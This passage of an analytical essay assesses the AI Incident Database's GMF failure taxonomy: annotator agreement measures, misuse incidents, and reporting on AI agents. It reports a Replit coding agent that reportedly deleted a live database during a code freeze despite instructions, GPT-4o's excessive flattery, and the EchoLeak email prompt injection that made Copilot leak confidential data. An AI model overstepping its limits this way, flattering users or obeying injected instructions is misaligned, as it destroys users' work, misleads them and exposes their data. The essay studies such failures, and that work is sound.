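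Suppose B had chosen Generalization Failure and Concept Drift instead. The annotators would have chosen no label in common, but they would still agree on 46 of the 50 labels, or 92%. Nearly all of this agreement comes from labels that have little to do with the incident, such as Misinformation Generation Hazard for a car that failed to brake. Adding another 50 irrelevant labels to the list would raise the original score from 96% to 98%, even though neither annotator had changed any judgments.

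Open tagging is also a problem because, if B creates a label after A has finished, the calculation would count the label's absence from A's record as a "no".

Counting a match only if two annotators choose exactly the same set of labels would be too harsh a way to avoid these problems. Annotators who agreed on four causes and differed on a fifth would get the same score as annotators who agreed on nothing. Exact matches would also be rare for an incident with several causes.

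The Jaccard index excludes labels that neither annotator applied, so it avoids the inflated scores. But it does not correct for chance agreement, which matters for common labels. If two annotators each applied Generalization Failure to a random half of 100 incidents, they would agree on about 50 by chance, both applying the label to about 25 and both omitting it from about 25.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. It subtracts that agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible improvement on chance. If two annotators agreed on 70 of 100 incidents and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa would be (70 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. An analyst could calculate kappa for each common label and use the Jaccard index for whole sets of labels.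 Kappa would be unreliable for rare labels without a large sample.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test of GMF would give every annotator the same fixed list of labels, with written definitions. The list should include "no technical failure", since annotators could reasonably disagree about whether an incident such as a deepfake scam involved one. A separate test could measure whether annotators working independently create similar labels.

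A test of agreement on GMF labels should include annotators from different specialties who did not design the taxonomy. They should work alone from the same reports, without seeing any existing GMF labels for the test incidents. The organisers should pick the incidents at random from groups with different amounts of technical detail, because a sample of only well-documented incidents would probably make agreement look too high.

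Annotators normally consult past incidents, so a test without them would not measure GMF as people use it. But if annotators can see past incidents, some of their agreement could come from copying the same old labels. The organisers could allow access to past incidents for only a random half of the sample. If annotators agreed more often when they had access, and mostly on labels that were already common in the incidents they consulted, copying would be the likely reason.

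The results should cover goals, methods and failure causes separately. Almost everyone would give a self-driving car the goal Autonomous Driving, so a combined score would hide disagreement about why the car crashed. Each result should appear both with and without the requirement that the levels match.

The same test could check Pittaras and McGregor's claim about opacity. Before coding began, other experts would rate how much information the reports gave about each system and its failure. If the claim is right, annotators should disagree most about the incidents with the least information. If they disagreed just as much about well-documented incidents, overlapping labels or different thresholds would be more likely explanations. The annotators could then discuss their mismatches and record the reason for each.

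Agreement would still not prove the labels correct, since two experts can make the same wrong guess. To check accuracy, the test would need some incidents whose causes investigators later established. Annotators would see only the early news reports, and the organisers would compare their labels with the investigators' findings. Less famous accidents would work better than the Uber crash, because many experts already know what investigators found in that case.

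Such a test would require little work. If two annotators each classified the same 50 incidents, they would complete 100 records. This would take about 5 to 8 hours in total at the faster of the two speeds that Pittaras and McGregor report, and 33 to 50 hours at the slower one.

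## Incidents and causes that the scheme captures poorly

Some incidents involve no technical failure, so better agreement between annotators would not help classify them. If a scammer uses a voice generator to convincingly impersonate somebody's daughter, the software has worked as designed. An annotator can record the goal and guess at the method, but has no accurate failure cause to enter.

### Harm from systems that work

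Paeth and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024. They noted that the database includes malicious uses of AI, such as deepfakes during Turkey's 2023 presidential election, and harms to society that nobody attributes to a technical fault. They said annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents, and linked to an ongoing GitHub discussion, issue 2704, about how to identify non-technical causes. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's GMF page still had fields only for technical failures.

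This answer makes sense for the voice scam, but other incidents are harder to place. In incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to the viewers who most doubted the 2020 US election. If engineers built the recommender to show people whatever they were likely to watch, it may have worked as designed. But GMF's definition of a failure cause includes faults in a system's specification, so an annotator could argue that the engineers gave the recommender the wrong objective.

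Deepfakes can raise the same question. An image generator that produces a fake nude of a real woman has worked as intended if its maker sells it for that purpose, but a safeguard has failed if the maker had tried to block such images.

### How common is misuse?

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a study of 499 incidents, gives some idea of how many incidents GMF would miss. The researchers combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two researchers trained together on a random tenth of the data, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, who suffered, up to two harms and every failure mode that applied, whether in the technology or in how people used it.

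| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

The figures for development, design and release add up to 239, and an incident can count toward more than one stage, so at least 260 of the 499 incidents (52%) had no recorded failure at any of those stages. Annotators using GMF would have little to record about the causes of these incidents.

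GMF fits text generators better than other generative systems. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, was common among the 219 incidents involving text. In incidents involving images, audio or video, malicious use was the most common failure mode.

Some incidents combine a technical failure with a human one. When people presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, the researchers recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the harm also depended on someone failing to check the text. GMF can record only the hallucination. A law firm that consulted the GMF labels would learn that the model hallucinated but not that someone failed to check its output, the failure the firm could fix itself.

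*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* warns that the press may over-report deepfakes because they are sensational, while companies have little incentive to disclose faults they find during development. The paper describes its analysis as "strictly correlative". The preprint described most of the incidents as "caused by" use-related issues, but the published version uses "associated with" instead.

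The result also applies only to generative AI. The researchers contrast it with a 2024 analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which Velázquez and colleagues found that most of the harms were not malicious. GMF's focus on technical failure therefore probably suited the database better when most of its incidents involved older kinds of AI.

The MIT labels cover the whole database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker in November 2026, about half of all reported incidents were intentionally caused. The figure was 51% on an older, undated page, the initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*. That page's counts imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, and Atherton reports that the first incident added in November 2025 was number 1254, so the page probably dates from around late 2025.

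Although the overall figure is stable, the share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The older page attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same years. GMF was designed for this kind of failure. Rapid growth in scams would reduce that share even if the number of malfunctions stayed the same.

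A language model assigned these labels, and the evidence for their accuracy is encouraging but limited. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on the right answers. On the questions about cause, including intent, all eight language models tested matched those answers more often than the two experts had originally matched each other.

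Even if the labels are accurate, 51% is only a rough guide to how many incidents GMF should leave out. An attacker can deliberately cause harm by exploiting a technical weakness. For example, the people who made unsuitable videos imitating children's cartoons presumably acted deliberately, but GMF's annotator could still record that YouTube's filters had failed. Conversely, an accident may involve no malfunction.

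If the true share is close to half, the database should record when GMF does not apply. An incident without GMF labels could be out of scope or not yet coded. A "no technical failure" option would separate the two and show how many in-scope incidents still need coding. If half of the database were out of scope and annotators had coded none of that half, GMF's coverage of in-scope incidents would be twice its coverage of the whole database.

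The MIT categories fill part of the gap. According to the AI Incident Database, they record whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. But they do not distinguish a scammer who used an unrestricted tool from one who got around a safeguard. This distinction matters because the tool's developer has a safeguard to repair only in the second case.

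### Systems that change during an incident

An incident can also involve several successive technical failures if the system changed while the harm continued. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (incident 101), the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Annotators cannot match causes to versions of a system without knowing when each version was in use.

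GMF does not record dates, so knowing them would not help much. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects loan applicants for three years. Its first model uses Regression and fails because of Underfitting. Its replacement uses a Neural Network and fails because of Distributional Bias. The GMF record would list two methods and two causes, which make four possible pairs, but only two of them are real. A researcher who tabulated methods against causes would count all four.

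The database's editors can sometimes split a long incident into shorter ones. They gave a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, its own incident number because enough reports described it separately from the wider Russian disinformation effort. Splitting works only when the sources separate the events, and Paeth and colleagues note that journalists often merge them into a larger story. The editors have also proposed a simpler kind of record, called a variant, for repeats of a known incident. A variant must have the same causes and involve the same systems as the original, so it would not cover the bank's second model.

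Attaching a date or version number to each label would be more direct. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend something similar for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They want every incident report to identify the exact version of the model and of the system around it, and developers to log what changed between versions.

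One of their examples is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together caused the problem. The difference between the versions before and after the update was therefore the best clue to the cause, and a record that combined the two versions would have hidden that difference.

### Methods that go out of date

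Any list of methods can also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues argue that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy designed before transformers. Maintainers could keep revising such a taxonomy, but old and new records would then no longer be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues present this as an open problem for taxonomies in general and do not claim that it has happened to GMF.

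GMF avoids the simplest version of the problem, which is having no tag for a newer technology, because open tagging lets annotators add one. Transformers were already in wide use when Pittaras and McGregor published the scheme in 2022. The most common methods on the AI Incident Database's GMF page include Transformer but not "other".

However, annotators can add suitable labels only if they keep coding new incidents and notice when the important differences between systems have changed. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. The GMF labels Code Generation and Transformer would probably both be correct, but they would fit a harmless autocomplete tool equally well. The incident was possible because the agent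 could delete the database and nobody had to approve each command.

Ezell and colleagues describe another failure that had little to do with the type of model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the text that a developer adds to every conversation to tell a chatbot how to behave. To fix this, xAI needed to change the prompt, not the model or its training data.

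Annotators could add labels for system prompts and for an agent's permissions. They may already have done so, since the GMF page shows only the five most common labels in each field. Ezell and colleagues expect the most common causes to change over time and suggest that reporting processes let investigators add new ones.

Even a recent scheme can leave many incidents unclassified. *The Agent Incident Registry* (September 2026), which covers only agents and similar systems, sorts the ways events began into eight families. One of these, "other", contains 113 of the 487 records (23%).

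Open tagging also does not keep old and new records comparable. One compromise would keep the list of methods open but add a few fixed questions that do not depend on the technology, such as whether a person had to approve the system's action. Annotators could answer this for a trading program from 2010 and an agent from 2026, so the two records could be compared on that point.

### What public reports leave out

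Even up-to-date labels would be shallow if the reports contained too little information. Ezell and colleagues criticize GMF on these grounds, citing incident 106, in which the Korean chatbot Luda made offensive remarks about minority groups. They note that the database attributed the remarks to "distributional bias" and argue that, with more information, investigators could identify a more precise cause, such as the instructions a company gave its human raters.

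Many developers pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to give the kinds of answers the raters preferred. Suppose the instructions told raters to reward edgy humour. The chatbot might then learn to insult minorities even if its original training text was well balanced. The developer would need to rewrite the instructions and collect new ratings, but an engineer who relied on the label Distributional Bias might waste time collecting more text.

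The example is more complicated than Ezell and colleagues suggest. A preview build of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* page lists six known failure causes: Adversarial Data, Distributional Bias, Unauthorized Data, Inadequate Anonymization, Inappropriate Training Content, and Unsafe Exposure or Access. Judging by their names, some of these concern the company's handling of personal data rather than the chatbot's offensive remarks. Luda also dates from December 2020, before developers routinely trained chatbots on human ratings, so poor instructions to raters are a more likely problem for later chatbots than for Luda.

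The criticism is still fair, because the six labels do not establish why Luda made the remarks. A snippet on the AI Incident Database's live page describes Luda as "taught hate speech", which suggests users influenced it, whereas the label Inappropriate Training Content suggests the developer's data was at fault. Someone with the training data and the chat logs could probably tell which explanation was right.

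Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information about agents. Because some of it is sensitive, they separate what an incident report should include from what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and session identifiers |
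| System documentation and access | The exact version, links to public documentation, and settings needed to rerun the system | Documents on training and testing, and logs of changes to data, feedback and training methods |
| Tools | What each tool was and what it allowed the agent to do | What the agent did with each tool, how it gained access, and any errors |

Instructions to raters would most likely be in the documents on training and feedback. Activity logs could show what a chatbot wrote and what prompted it, but not why training had made that answer likely.

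For some incidents, the logs would be more useful. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts show that the software around the model failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a request from its user or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The GMF label Lack of Adversarial Robustness would fit both.

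The model's written reasoning could help investigators decide between the two, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They also acknowledge that the logs may no longer exist. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing.

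Full access to internal records would probably let annotators move many causes from "potential" to "known", but some would stay uncertain. OpenAI had all of its own records on GPT-4o and could still offer only a hypothesis about what caused the flattery. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where the law requires reporting. Nobody can directly observe, for example, whether a harm would have happened without the AI system.

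### Recording how agents fail

*The Agent Incident Registry* tests how well public sources alone can answer a more specific set of questions. Its researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a supporting source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event.

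The registry has fields for many details that GMF lacks, including the part of the system involved, how independently the agent acted, what triggered the event and which safeguards the source mentions. Another field records who acted. In 36 records, a person acted on an AI system's output, and GMF omits this human step in the court cases.

The researchers also enter "unknown" when a source does not mention something, so that readers do not mistake a gap in the reporting for evidence that a system had no safeguards. GMF has no equivalent, but its annotators could adopt this practice without gathering new information.

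The registry avoids the problem of deepfakes by excluding them. GMF's maintainers cannot exclude them, because the AIID's editors decide which incidents enter the database.

Recording what triggered an event can help show which failures a set of tests does not cover. The registry includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands unprompted. The researchers compared these with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test begins with an attacker's hidden instruction. A developer who relied on those tests alone would not check for failures like the one at Replit. GMF's fields could not support this comparison because they do not systematically record whether an attacker was involved.

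The labels warrant some caution. One person assigned or settled them, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so the registry has no measure of how often reviewers would agree independently. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

A larger limitation is that the sources often lack the information the registry is meant to record. In 390 of the 487 records (80%), it is unknown whether a safeguard held or failed. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to describe the tools an agent could use, but the registry's field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records.
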